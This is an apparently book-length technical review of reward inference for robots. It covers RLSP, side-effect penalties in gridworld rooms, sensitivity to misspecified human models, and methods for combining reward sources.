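In the vase room, Alice has walked to the black door without breaking the vase. The designed reward is for reaching the purple door and does not account for the vase. The features are the number of broken vases, whether the robot is standing on carpet, and whether it is at each door.

RLSP infers a negative weight on broken vases, so the robot walks around the vase. The two penalties also prevent the robot from breaking it, because both count a broken vase as damage.

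RLSP also infers a small positive weight on carpet. Alice doesn't prefer carpet, but most of her possible routes to the black door cross some, so a preference for it helps explain how she got there. The error is harmless in this room, but it shows that RLSP can treat something that was on Alice's way as something she wanted.

The next room adds a toy train that runs along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The true reward penalises broken trains as well as broken vases, while the designed reward still covers only the purple door. New features record whether the train is broken and which square it is on.

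The deviation agent immediately breaks the train to keep it where it was. Breaking the train is also a change, but it can be a smaller change than letting the train move. Suppose each square of the track has its own indicator. A train that has moved differs from the original state in two indicators, one now off and one now on, for a distance of about 1.4. A train broken on its original square differs only in the feature for breakage, for a distance of 1.

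The reachability agent has no such incentive, because the train would also have moved if the robot had done nothing. Breaking the train can't be undone, so the agent goes around it. The RLSP agent takes the same route. It infers a negative weight on broken trains, for the same reason as with vases, and no weight on any particular train position. The train moves regardless of what Alice wants, so a preference about its position wouldn't help explain the state of the room.

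Krakovna and colleagues predicted that RLSP would interfere with changes it didn't cause. RLSP left the train alone, so relying on the state of the room at arrival doesn't always lead to interference. But a train can return to a square it has left, whereas eaten sushi can't be restored. None of the five rooms contains an irreversible change that happens on its own and that Alice would welcome.

### Apples that nobody asked for

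The apple room tests whether the robot can learn a task. It has a basket and three apple trees. The basket was empty when Alice started, and it holds two apples when the robot arrives. The true reward is for harvesting apples, but the designed reward is zero everywhere.

With a reward of zero, every course of action is equally good for the literal agent, so its behavior is arbitrary. The deviation agent does nothing, since it can lose reward but never gain any. The reachability agent doesn't harvest apples either. The RLSP agent does harvest them, and it infers a positive weight on apples in the basket, a negative weight on apples on trees and a small positive weight on carrying an apple.

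Only the weight on the basket matches what Alice wants. The other two appear because Alice had to take each apple off a tree and hold it before putting it in the basket. All three weights lead to the same behaviour in this room, but in an orchard without a basket, a robot with the same weights might still strip the trees.

The apple room also shows that an inferred reward can favour changing the room. Reward is a weighted sum of features, and the researchers described the room by the number of apples. If the second apple in the basket was worth something, a third must be worth just as much, so the robot keeps picking even though it has no evidence about a third apple. A feature such as "the basket holds exactly two apples" would have explained the same room and led the robot to stop.

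No penalty could have passed this test, because penalties only subtract reward and the test started with none. The result shows that RLSP can do something penalties were never meant to do, but not that it avoids side effects better than they do.

### The battery that Alice used

The battery room is a fairer test because an agent has to tell a harmless change from a harmful one. It has no vases or carpets, and the train can no longer break, but it stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. The robot can pick up batteries and put them in the train, but nobody replaces the ones it uses. Two batteries were lying in the room when Alice started, and one is left when the robot arrives.

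Alice wants the train to keep running and the robot to be at the purple door. In the easy version, the designed reward includes both goals, so the literal agent succeeds. In the hard version, the reward includes only the door, and the literal agent lets the train run down.

Both penalties treat using the battery as damage. In the easy version, the reward for a running train can outweigh a small penalty, so the table gives these agents a partial pass. In the hard version, the designed reward gives no reward for using the battery, so shrinking the penalty doesn't help.

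The reachability agent even has a reason to let the train stop. The train would have stopped anyway if the robot had done nothing, so the agent is not penalized for it. The agent is penalized for using a battery, because it can never again reach the states in which that battery is still in place. The deviation agent treats a used battery and a stopped train simply as changes.

The RLSP agent succeeds because it uses the missing battery as evidence of what Alice wants. One battery is gone and the train is running, so Alice probably made the effort to put it in, and she would presumably approve of the robot doing the same with the other. The robot picks up the remaining battery, waits at the purple door and leaves only to deliver the battery to the train.

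The inference has a flaw here too. RLSP concludes that Alice wants the train to run and also that she dislikes batteries. Suppose she had one opportunity to deliver a battery, and consider three possibilities with equal priors:

| What Alice values | Probability that she delivers it | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| A running train, worth 2 to her | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Having one battery fewer, worth 2 to her | 0.88 | 0.39 |
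| Neither | 0.50 | 0.22 |

The first two explanations fit the delivery equally well, so simulating the past cannot distinguish them. The robot can act without knowing which is right, because delivering the last battery is good under both and is worth about 1.6 on average. The difference would matter in a room with a drawer full of spares, because a robot that thought Alice disliked batteries might get rid of them.

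Shah and colleagues aren't sure that a robot should act on inferred tasks at all, because it may carry out those instead of the task Alice set. In the hard battery room, Alice asked the robot only to go to the door, and its trips to the train are welcome because the researchers decided she would want them.

### The vase that Alice never passed

In the last room, Alice started in the bottom left corner. The vase is far from the shortest route to her goal, but it is on the robot's route to the purple door. Of the agents that use a method for avoiding side effects, only the RLSP agent breaks the vase.

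The two penalties don't depend on what Alice did, so they protect this vase just as they protected the one in the first room. RLSP, which depends entirely on her actions, gives broken vases a weight close to zero, so the robot takes the shortest path. Shah and Krasheninnikov explain that Alice could have reached the vase only by a very long detour, and that pasts with such a detour are so improbable that they contribute little to the likelihood.

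RLSP fails the distant vase test because of the same reasoning that lets it pass the hard battery test. It infers that Alice values something only if she would have acted differently had she not valued it. Delivering a battery took effort, but she would have left the distant vase alone whether or not she valued it. A penalty on change assumes that everything should stay as it is, which is correct for the vase but not for the battery.

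A cautious planner with a range of possible weights could still have gone around the vase, as the lava robot went around the lava. This robot had only RLSP's single estimate, which was close to zero, so it had no reason to be cautious.

### When the robot doesn't know where Alice started

A real robot wouldn't know the exact state Alice started from, so Shah and colleagues repeated the tests with a robot that treated every possible starting state as equally likely. This robot did not break the far-away vase.

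If Alice had started at the purple door, her shortest route to the black door would have gone through the vase. Once the robot allows for that starting point, an intact vase is no longer guaranteed, so it counts as some evidence that she avoided the vase.

The vase example from the previous section, where one of three equally good routes broke the vase, can show the size of the effect. Suppose Alice started either at a place like that or somewhere from which no sensible route passes the vase. After one trip that left the vase intact, the robot compares three weights on breaking it, with equal priors.

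| Weight on breaking the vase | She started near it | She started far away | Either, with equal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| +2 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Average weight | −0.8 | 0 | −0.3 |

A robot that doesn't know the starting point learns a little about the vase where it would otherwise have learned nothing, and learns less where it would otherwise have learned a lot. Shah and colleagues found the second effect in the ordinary vase room and the train room, where the penalty on broken vases was weaker when the starting point was unknown.

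"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" describes the improvement as counterintuitive and attributes it to reduced overfitting. With a known start, only a few pasts fit the room, and RLSP overfits to their details. For example, once the robot considered many starting points, most of which didn't lead Alice over carpet, the weight on carpet correctly fell to almost zero.

The other weights shifted in ways that make sense:

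- The penalty on broken trains grew slightly, possibly because Alice had more chances to break the train in pasts where she started close to it.
- The weight on apples in the basket fell. The basket might already have held one or two apples when she started, in which case she had picked fewer and presumably cared less.
- The dislike of batteries weakened a little, since one might already have been missing.
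- The train's running out of charge acquired a tiny positive weight. Alice must have delivered the battery two steps before the robot arrived, so if the train had started with very little charge, she had let it stop when she could have prevented it.

Despite these shifts, the robot picked apples and delivered the battery in both versions. With an unknown start, the RLSP agent therefore did what Alice wanted in all five rooms.

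The robot spares the far-away vase partly by mistake, so this result doesn't clearly repair the method's main weakness. Alice started in the corner and never had to avoid the vase. Because the robot assumes she could have started in many places, it wrongly infers that she took care not to break it, and it would infer the same about an empty cardboard box in that spot. But someone who has lived in a house for years has set out from nearly everywhere in it, so assuming many starting points may describe a real home better than assuming one.

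### Guessing how long Alice has been there

The robot also has to assume a value for T, the number of steps Alice acted before the robot arrived. Shah and colleagues varied this assumption while keeping the true value fixed, and measured how much of the best possible true reward the robot earned. They left the starting point unknown because a wrong T is often incompatible with a known start. For example, if Alice needed ten steps to get from her starting point to where she is now, the robot can't assume she took only five.

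The robot did worse when it assumed Alice had been acting for too short a time. One or two actions could serve almost any goal, so the robot remained unsure what she wanted.

Overestimating T, the length of the past, had a different effect on the robot's conclusions about what to do than on its conclusions about what to avoid, which it did not harm. A vase that has survived 100 steps is stronger evidence of care than one that has survived ten, so a robot that overestimates T becomes more convinced, correctly, that it should not break the vase.

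Assuming that Alice had been in the room for longer weakened the robot's conclusions about tasks. Suppose a trip to pick an apple takes ten steps, and Alice makes each possible trip with probability exp(w) / (1 + exp(w)), where w is what an apple is worth to her after allowing for the effort. If the robot thinks she has been there for 20 steps, she has picked apples on both possible trips, so w must be high. If it thinks she has been there for 100 steps, she has picked apples on only two of ten possible trips. The best-fitting w is then about −1.4, which means she usually prefers not to go. The real apple room is more complicated, but the robot's performance there fell for the same reason.

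A long horizon caused the most trouble in the battery room. With an assumed horizon of 100 steps, the only possible past is one in which Alice waited until step 98 to put the battery in. Hardly any reward function would make her do that, so the robot had no good explanation to learn from.

In the worst cases, the robot performed about as well as an agent that followed the designed reward alone. Shah and colleagues conclude that a wrong T doesn't make RLSP harmful. The results suggest guessing a high value for T if the robot's main purpose is to avoid damage.

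The researchers warn that this tolerance may be specific to their gridworlds. None of the five rooms contains a half-finished plan, but people make plans that take months. A robot that sees only the end of such a plan could infer bad rewards, particularly if it also knows little about the initial state.

### Adding the two rewards together

All of these results depend on a tuned number, λ. Shah and colleagues multiplied the designed weights by λ, then added them to the inferred weights.

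In his doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah says the inferred reward has a "status quo bias" because it favors leaving things alone. The designed reward favors a change, so λ must be set to balance the two rewards. If λ is too small, the robot stays where it is or heads for Alice's old destination, and if it is too large, the robot walks through the vase.

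The obvious way to tune λ in a gridworld is to try several values and keep the one that earns the most true reward, but this is impossible in a house, where the true reward is unknown. The researchers also tuned the penalties' trade-offs, so the comparison between agents is fair, but each result shows how an agent performs with a well-chosen setting.

They also tried an alternative method, which centres RLSP's prior on the designed reward so that the weights it returns already include the specified task. To compare the two methods, they fixed λ at 1 and varied the width of the prior in both. A wider prior lets the inferred weights grow larger, which has much the same effect as a smaller λ. They used the vase, train and battery rooms but not the apple room, where the designed reward is zero and the two methods are identical.

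The methods performed very similarly, with some evidence that adding the rewards was slightly more robust. The similarity is unsurprising because the two priors differ only for features of the task itself, such as being at the purple door. The designed reward gives the forgotten features a weight of zero, so both priors are centred on zero for the features that RLSP has to infer.

Adding the two rewards also has the practical advantage that they don't need to share a list of features. Alice could write hers in terms of doors while the robot infers one about vases and trains.

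Neither method determines which reward should take priority when they conflict, and the researchers would prefer the robot to notice the conflict and ask Alice. The dissertation develops this idea with a model in which the robot has to maximise a reward that only the person knows. The robot gets its prior from the state of the room and updates it based on whatever the person later says or does.

Rohin Shah, one of the paper's two lead authors, has also suggested connecting RLSP to inverse reward design. A robot could first infer a range of possible rewards from the reward Alice wrote for its training environment, then use that range as its prior when it observes her house. He thought such a robot might avoid lava without risk-averse planning, because it could find evidence in the house that is missing from the designed reward. Testing this would require a new environment, since Lavaland has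 no signs that anyone has lived there.

### Whether the comparison was fair

The same problem affects the comparison with penalties. Shah and colleagues built their rooms to contain the results of a person's past choices, which RLSP depends on. They didn't run RLSP on the older gridworlds for side effects, such as the sushi restaurant and the box in the corridor, which contain no such results.

Rohin Shah has said that RLSP would very likely fail in the older grids. In the box grid, for instance, an agent that assumed somebody had been walking around for a while might conclude that she wanted the box where it was, because it still blocks the way. He argues that such a failure wouldn't count against the method, because RLSP uses a fact about real surroundings that the older grids leave out. He sees this as a common weakness of benchmarks, since their designers can't include a feature of the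 real problem until someone realises it matters.

He adds that the older grids suit penalties on change better than methods that infer values, which need somebody whose values they can infer. A penalty is supposed to work without any knowledge of human values, so a bare grid where one action plainly does more damage than another is a reasonable test of it.

This is a good reason not to use the old grids, but it doesn't make the new ones neutral tests. Success in a room built around the method's main assumption shows that the inference works when that assumption holds. Rohin Shah expects that a version of RLSP with learned features and a good enough model of the world would solve most of the older test cases if they were placed in a realistic setting, but the five rooms can't confirm this.

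Three of the rooms, with the vase, the train and the far-away vase, test whether the robot avoids damage that the designed reward doesn't mention, which is what penalties were designed to prevent. The reachability agent passed all three. RLSP passed two when it knew where Alice had started and all three when it didn't, so these rooms don't show that it is better than penalties at avoiding such damage. RLSP's clear advantage came in the apple room and the hard battery case, where the robot had to make a change that nobody had asked for.

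Later work on penalties continued to use grids with no history before the agent starts. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward an agent for remaining able to carry out tasks that someone might give it later. An agent that breaks the vase, for example, can no longer put flowers in it. To stop the agent from interfering just to keep future tasks possible, such as by taking food away from a person who is about to eat it, they count a future task only to the extent that it would also have been achievable if the agent had done nothing.

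The experiments used the sushi and box grids, a vase grid and two versions of the puzzle game Sokoban, one with two boxes and one with three. In these versions, the agent collects coins and can reach them faster by pushing boxes into places they can't be moved out of. An agent with no penalty caused two such side effects per episode with two boxes and three with three boxes. The new method, computed exactly, caused none with two boxes but ran out of memory with three. A neural-network approximation ran on both versions but averaged 0.53 side effects with two boxes and 1.04 with three.

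That comparison did not include RLSP. Krakovna and colleagues call RLSP promising but object that someone has to supply its features, which adds to the designer's work. This objection applies to all five rooms.

In environments without randomness, their new method gives an agent the same incentives as relative reachability, so we would expect it to protect both vases in Shah and colleagues' rooms and leave the last battery where it is. They do suggest that people's feedback could teach an agent which future tasks matter. An agent that had learned that Alice cares about a running train might then use the battery, but it would be relying on knowledge of her values.

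Rohin Shah thinks that a penalty can't easily prevent every catastrophe, let the agent do what people want, and avoid depending on human values all at once. With a strong penalty the agent does too little, with a weak one it can still cause a disaster, and he suspects that settings in between have both problems. Inferring preferences from a room does depend on human values, but it lets the agent make the changes people like.

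He describes the goal as preventing some bad outcomes, though not every catastrophe, and learning more about what people want without asking more of the person in charge. He also warns against making the inferred reward a robot's only objective. One of his reasons is that a robot without a good model of people's mistakes can't do better than the people it learns from, and would mostly keep things as they are.

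## When the model of the human is wrong

Inverse reward design and RLSP draw the right conclusions only if people behave roughly as the observation model assumes. Inverse reward design assumes that Alice writes rewards that work well in training, and RLSP assumes that she has been acting in the room to get what she wants. In some experiments so far, a simulated Alice followed exactly the formula the robot used to interpret her, so the robot couldn't be wrong about how she chose. Real people won't follow it exactly, and the robot may also be wrong about the world they live in.

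### Dust and packing boxes

Rohin Shah has described two ways RLSP would misread an ordinary home. In one, the robot can distinguish a dusty vase from a clean one, but its model of the world doesn't include dust settling by itself. It therefore infers that Alice made the vase dusty because she likes it that way.

Suppose cleaning the vase would take Alice 3 points of effort, and the mistaken robot thinks that making it dusty would have taken her the same amount. The table shows what each robot infers when it finds a dusty vase.

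| Weight on a dusty vase | Prior | Robot knows that dust settles | Robot thinks Alice put it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| +2 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.83 |

The robot that knows about dust learns very little, but the other is 83% sure that Alice likes dust, because it gives as much weight to effort it only imagines as to real effort.

The other case arises when Alice is partway through a plan, because RLSP assumes that her plan ended when the robot arrived. If the robot arrives the day before she moves house, it finds rooms full of packing boxes and infers that she likes having boxes around. She wants them only for the move, which the robot's model of her leaves out because it hasn't happened yet. In the apple room, a milder confusion between means and ends produced the small positive weight on carrying an apple.

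Shah says there was no good reason to assume that the plan had ended. He and his colleagues took the assumption from an existing method for learning from demonstrations, where it makes more sense because a demonstration does end. They noticed the mistake when the work was nearly finished and kept the assumption because the results were good enough.

RLSP also assumes that a single person with unchanging preferences arranged the room. In a shared flat, it would attribute one person's mess and another's tidying to the same person. More generally, Shah expects slight errors about the dynamics, the features or the available actions to cause large errors in the inferred reward.

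### Options the person never had

A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that thinks she also considered the cheaper, fuller packet beside it will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) uses this example to introduce the problem of a robot being wrong about the choice set, the options a person is choosing from.

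Inverse reward design depends on such a set of options, as the grass example showed, and so does learning from the state of a room. In the room, Alice's options are the states she could have reached in the time she had, so misjudging how long she has been there also means misjudging her options.

Freedman and colleagues measured the harm caused by a wrong model of the human in four 20-by-20 gridworlds. Each cell contains an amount of lava between 0 and 1, and the goal, worth 2 points, is in the bottom right corner. The true reward penalises lava and every extra step. A simulated person demonstrates the best path from a limited list, and the robot infers the two penalties from that path while assuming the person chose from a different list. It then plans for the average reward.

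The researchers generated 24 pairs of lists for each type of error. They measured how much true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. They left out cases where the person chose a path that wasn't on the robot's list, since the robot would then know something was wrong and could fall back on safe behaviour. The table gives the average losses, where a negative number means the mistaken robot did better.

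| The robot's list | Best path is on both lists | Best path is only on the robot's list |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some real options | 0.04 | cannot happen |
| Adds imaginary options | −0.04 | 0.23 |
| Does both | −0.001 | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero for every type of error, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't change enough to alter its route. When the best path was on both lists, even the average loss was close to zero. Freedman and colleagues prove a general result that partly explains this. If the person would demonstrate the same path whichever list she had, then swapping the two lists turns a loss of 0.5 into a gain of 0.5. If both arrangements are equally likely, the gains and losses cancel out.

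A wrong list can help because the robot may learn something true from an option Alice never had. The imaginary lava path in the earlier grass example helped this way, while the imaginary footbridge misled the robot.

Still, the theorem is only limited reassurance, because it concerns averages over errors in both directions, and a real robot's errors are not guaranteed to be balanced this way.

The largest losses came when the robot's list contained a better path than any the person had and also left out some of her real options. The robot lost 24.7 points with one such pair of lists, while the largest loss from any pair in the two neighbouring cells of the table was 1.6. A few extreme cases account for much of the high average.

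In a smaller example, Alice can choose between a path with three lava cells and one with four, and she demonstrates the one with three. The robot considers lava weights of −1, 0 and +1 equally likely, and β is 1.

| Lava cells on the paths the robot thinks she had | Lava is bad | Lava is harmless | Lava is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 (correct) | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 0, 1, 3 or 4 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
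| 0, 1 or 3 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.70 |

In the last row, Alice's path has the most lava of any on the robot's list, so the robot concludes that she likes lava, when in fact she chose the path with the least lava she could. In the middle row, the robot still knows that she turned down a path with four lava cells, which makes it less sure that she likes lava. In a similar case from the experiment, the demonstrated path was the longest on the robot's list and crossed the most lava, and the robot inferred that the person wanted to maximise both.

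Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot that is unsure which options a person considered should list more rather than fewer, and perhaps check the list with the person. But a long list didn't prevent a loss in their most realistic test. They simulated a person who considers only paths that finish at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests an ending. The robot's list also included a path that avoids the lava altogether but doesn't finish at the goal. The person didn't consider that path, so she demonstrated a long one through lava. The robot assumed she had rejected the safer path, and lost 0.67 points as a result.

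### How good the model has to be

We might still hope that a nearly correct model of Alice leads to a nearly correct reward. Two groups of researchers have studied this mathematically for inverse reinforcement learning, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers a robot that knows exactly how a person behaves in every state. The robot looks for a reward that, under its model of the person, would produce this behaviour. The paper measures the distance between the inferred and true rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and at 1 they rank them in the opposite order. Most pairs of rewards are close to 0.5 apart, so an error of that size means the robot has learned almost nothing useful.

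Some mistakes do no harm on this measure. If Alice is noisily rational and the robot has the wrong value for how noisy she is, the reward it infers still ranks every policy correctly. But Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible if the robot is even slightly wrong about how much she discounts later rewards, or about the dynamics. Both results cover perfect rationality as well as the usual models of noisy rationality.

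To see why, suppose that each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.99 for Alice, but the robot thinks it multiplies it by 0.98. She can walk straight home or stop at a shop. If we take any reward function, add 990 points to the step into the shop, and subtract 1,000 from the step out of it, her behavior stays the same. The 1,000 points come one step later, so they are worth 990 to her and the two changes cancel.

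With a discount factor of 0.98, the later loss is worth only 980, so the change makes stopping look 10 points better. With numbers ten times as large, it would look 100 points better, and with the signs reversed, it would look worse. Alice behaves the same way under all these reward functions, so the robot can't tell which one is hers. But with the robot's own discounting, stopping is good under some of these functions and bad under others.

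Skalse and Abate illustrate errors about the dynamics with a slippery grid, where a person who tries to move right goes right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 point for each of these movements. Another gives −1, 3 and 1, which also averages 1. With matching values for the other directions, the two rewards are equivalent for someone on the slippery grid. If the robot treats the grid as non-slippery, it goes right under one reward and left under the other.

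They also show that small errors in the observed behaviour can lead a robot to infer the wrong preferences. Two people with very weak but opposite preferences both act almost at random, so a robot that gets the behaviour slightly wrong could mistake one for the other. Excluding very weak preferences doesn't remove the problem, because other pairs of rewards also produce nearly the same behaviour.

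Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also show, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, that for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the robot's model predicts but whose reward the robot gets badly wrong. The construction is contrived, because it changes the person's behaviour only at the actions the robot happened to observe.

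They then show that the error stays under control if two conditions hold. There has to be a single reward function that best explains the demonstrations. The person's choices also have to respond smoothly to her preferences, in a sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if making chocolate more rewarding leads someone to choose vanilla less often, making it more rewarding still must never lead her back to vanilla. Under these conditions,

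average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model

where c measures how strongly the smoothness condition holds. The error in the human model is the average difference between her real and predicted action probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match. A better model therefore gives a tighter limit on the error.

Hong and colleagues also give upper bounds on the error in the human model when the robot is wrong about discounting or dynamics. These bounds shrink in proportion to the mistake, but they can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the upper bound on the divergence is 500, which is too large to rule out anything of interest.

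#### Tests with biased people

The case for optimism therefore rests more on their experiments. In three gridworlds, a simulated person could walk past lava to a distant goal or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1 point. The robot had to infer how much the goal was worth. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction, and in some tests the person underestimated that chance. In others, she cared too little about later rewards. As these biases grew, the robot's error rose gradually.

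Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. The robot had to infer the landing pad's location from simulated players who misjudged the thrusters or were still learning.

They also collected landings from ten real people, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these players, then changed the robot's model of the player in stages from a near-perfect player towards the imitation. The robot's estimate of the landing pad's position kept improving. This is encouraging, but the model was moving directly towards the program that supplied the behaviour, and psychologists trying to improve a model of human behaviour don't know which direction leads to the way people actually behave.

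#### Why the two results differ

For Skalse and Abate, a model of the human fails if even one possible true reward would lead the robot badly astray. Hong and colleagues study the average error instead, and they assume there is no ambiguity of the kind the shop example relies on. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases, and that nobody knows how often the smoothness condition holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that even a simple navigation problem can violate it.

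The number of things the robot has to infer also matters. In the shop example, any step could have any reward, so an error of 0.01 in the discount factor could hide a disagreement of any size. Suppose instead that the only unknown is the value of a goal, as in Hong and colleagues' grids, and that the goal is ten steps further away than the waypoint. With the same two discount factors, the robot would overestimate the goal's value by about 11%, but this error could not lead it to conclude that the goal is bad.

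Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. Most of the gridworlds here restrict rewards by using hand-picked features. A robot with one weight each for dirt, grass and lava can't represent a reward that adds 990 points to one step and removes 1,000 from the next. The short list of features gives the robot some protection, which it would lose if it had a separate weight for every state.

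Neither result makes the dust case less worrying. The robot there has a short list of features, but its error about the world is large.

### Whether a robot could learn the human model too

If an assumed model of Alice is risky, a robot could try to learn the model from her behaviour along with her reward. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that this can't work without further assumptions. As Skalse and Abate summarise the result, nobody can learn both from a single data set by looking for the simplest combination. The argument goes roughly like this:

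1. A robot sees only what Alice does. Her behaviour results from her preferences together with her way of acting on them, which may be irrational.
2. Very different combinations produce the same behaviour. If Alice always walks around lava, she may dislike lava and be good at getting what she wants. She may instead love lava and be perfectly bad at getting what she wants. Or she may want nothing at all and walk around lava out of habit.
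3. More observations of the same kind don't help, because all these combinations predict the same actions.
4. Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. But an Alice who always does the worst thing by her own lights is about as simple to describe as one who always does the best, and an Alice with no preferences may be simpler still. The truth about a real person, with her particular biases, is probably more complicated than any of them.
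5. So a preference for simplicity won't lead the robot to her real preferences, and it needs some assumption about people that it can't get from watching them.

One reply is that we already have assumptions of this kind and should use them. Nobody seriously thinks that people systematically pursue what they hate. Inverse reward design and RLSP do this by assuming noisy rationality, which lets them avoid the impossibility result. But Alice's behaviour alone can't show whether that assumption is right.

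The reply works well against the idea that Alice loves lava but always avoids it. It works less well when both explanations of a behavior are plausible. Someone who keeps eating cake may like cake best, or she may want to eat healthily but keep giving in, and we can't tell which from common sense.

Another reply is to learn people's biases from many tasks at once. Hong and colleagues cite a study that tried this and concluded it was difficult without prior knowledge, as we would expect from the argument. They also cite a more encouraging finding that a robot that knows a person's bias can sometimes learn more from her than from someone who acts perfectly. This fits the earlier flight example, where Alice revealed more by choosing between two inferior flights.

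The robot could also use other kinds of evidence, such as what Alice says. It would need a separate observation model for speech, since people don't always say what they want. But if one source of evidence conflicts with the other, the robot learns that at least one of its models is wrong.

### Backing off when two sources disagree

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) starts with an example in which two methods of inference disagree. Alice says she wants avocado toast, but in the past she has almost always chosen cake. One method is confident that she prefers toast, and the other is confident that she prefers cake.

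The standard approach multiplies the two likelihoods, which combines the evidence correctly if both models are right. When the models conflict, every candidate reward is very improbable according to at least one of them. Once rescaled to sum to one, the probabilities depend on small details of models that have already failed. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the robot to spread its beliefs over a broader range of rewards instead.

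They assume that the robot will keep learning while it works, since nobody wants a household robot that must find out how to paint the walls before it will bake a cake. It therefore has to act on what it knows, ask useful questions and avoid closing off options that it may later need. From these uses they derive four requirements for the combined beliefs:

- They should include rewards that take some weights from one source and some from the other, in case each source got different features wrong.
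- They should include compromises between the two. Suppose Alice says she wants the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest, and the options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. If an hour matters as much to her as a dollar, the $2 flight is best, and if it matters one and a half times as much, the $6 flight is. The robot should consider all four.
- Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the combined beliefs should lead to it too. Otherwise the robot would be too unsure to do anything.
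- The behaviour favoured by each source should be about equally likely, so that one source doesn't drown out the other.

The requirements conflict because a robot that gives more weight to agreement between its two sources can act with more confidence, but has less protection if both are wrong.

#### Multitask inverse reward design

Multitask inverse reward design (MIRD) mixes behaviours instead of reward weights. The robot draws a random proportion, say 30%. It simulates a set of paths in which 30% come from an agent pursuing one reward and 70% from an agent pursuing the other. Then it runs inverse reinforcement learning as if one person had produced all the paths. This gives one candidate reward, and repeating the process with new proportions gives a distribution over rewards.

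Inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward whose behaviour has the same average feature counts as the demonstrations, so every candidate produces feature counts between those of the two original rewards. Since the true reward is a weighted sum of features, a noisily rational robot that follows any candidate does at least as well, on average, as one that follows the worse of the two original rewards.

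A variant called MIRD-IF, for "independent features", also simulates agents whose rewards mix weights from both sources. This gives broader coverage but takes more computation. If the two sources disagree about 20 features, there are more than a million ways to mix their weights.

The table compares these methods with two simpler ones. The Gaussian method treats each source as the true reward plus bell-shaped noise.

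| Method | Includes mixed weights | Includes all compromises | Respects agreement | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the two rewards | no | no | partly | no |
| Gaussian | yes | yes | no | no |
| MIRD | no | no | fully | yes |
| MIRD-IF | yes | yes | weakly | yes |

Shah and colleagues added the rewards when they used RLSP. This produces a single reward with no uncertainty, so the robot has no reason to keep its options open.

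#### The cooking tests

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the methods in a small kitchen gridworld. The robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough that it can then make into cake or toast, and it can't reverse any of these steps. Its planner penalises actions that would make it harder to pursue other rewards the robot still considers possible.

In one test, the first source gave 3 points for cake, the second gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. The MIRD robot made dough, because neither source would lead to pasta. The MIRD-IF robot left the flour alone, because Alice might want neither cake nor toast, in which case pasta would be best. The researchers count each result as a success under one requirement and a failure under another. Which robot we'd prefer depends on how likely we think both sources are to be wrong.

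Another test combined a reward inferred by RLSP with a designed reward. RLSP inferred a small positive weight on cake, about 0.1, because there was already a cake in the kitchen. The designed reward gave cake a weight of 1. Every method except the Gaussian one made another cake. The Gaussian method's average weight on cake was 0.55, but its standard deviation of 0.71 left a probability of about 22% that Alice disliked cake. Too much uncertainty can therefore keep a method from acting on a preference that both sources support.

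In a final test, one source rewarded toast and the other gave a smaller reward for cake. The best response was to make dough and then stop. The robot that added the rewards always made toast. With MIRD and MIRD-IF, the larger reward was least likely to determine the robot's behavior, but the robot sometimes did nothing because inverse reinforcement learning had given dough a negative weight.

These are small tests, with five random seeds each and no human participants. The researchers didn't test how well the methods support asking questions, although they derived some of the requirements from that use. MIRD helps only if the sources disagree. If Alice's written reward leaves out a vase that she never walked past, both that reward and the one inferred by RLSP will give the vase a weight of about zero. Because the two agree, MIRD would let the robot break the vase.

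### Mistakes in the user's picture of the robot

In the cases so far, the robot misunderstands Alice or her surroundings. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) studies the case where Alice misunderstands the robot. She writes a reward by imagining what the robot will do with it, but she may be wrong about what it can do.

In one framework, the human starts with expectations about which states the robot will visit and how often. For example, she may expect it to reach the target at some point and never touch lava. She then writes a reward that would meet these expectations in the world as she imagines it. The reward is misspecified if some policy that is optimal for it in the real world violates at least one expectation. Unlike the definition in earlier sections, this one doesn't require a true reward.

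Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that a single correct reward may not exist. Suppose a robot can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and Alice mixes up which is which. Any reward that looks right to her will make the robot press the unsafe one. They conclude that inverse reward design can't solve such problems, because it looks for one reward that suits both the environment Alice had in mind and the real one.

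The example depends on rewarding the robot only for pressing switches. It can't earn reward in an end state because it takes no action there. If Alice could reward it for being in the safe state, the same reward would work whichever switch led there. This is a good reason to reward outcomes where possible, and it weakens the example as an objection to inverse reward design.

#### Asking about states

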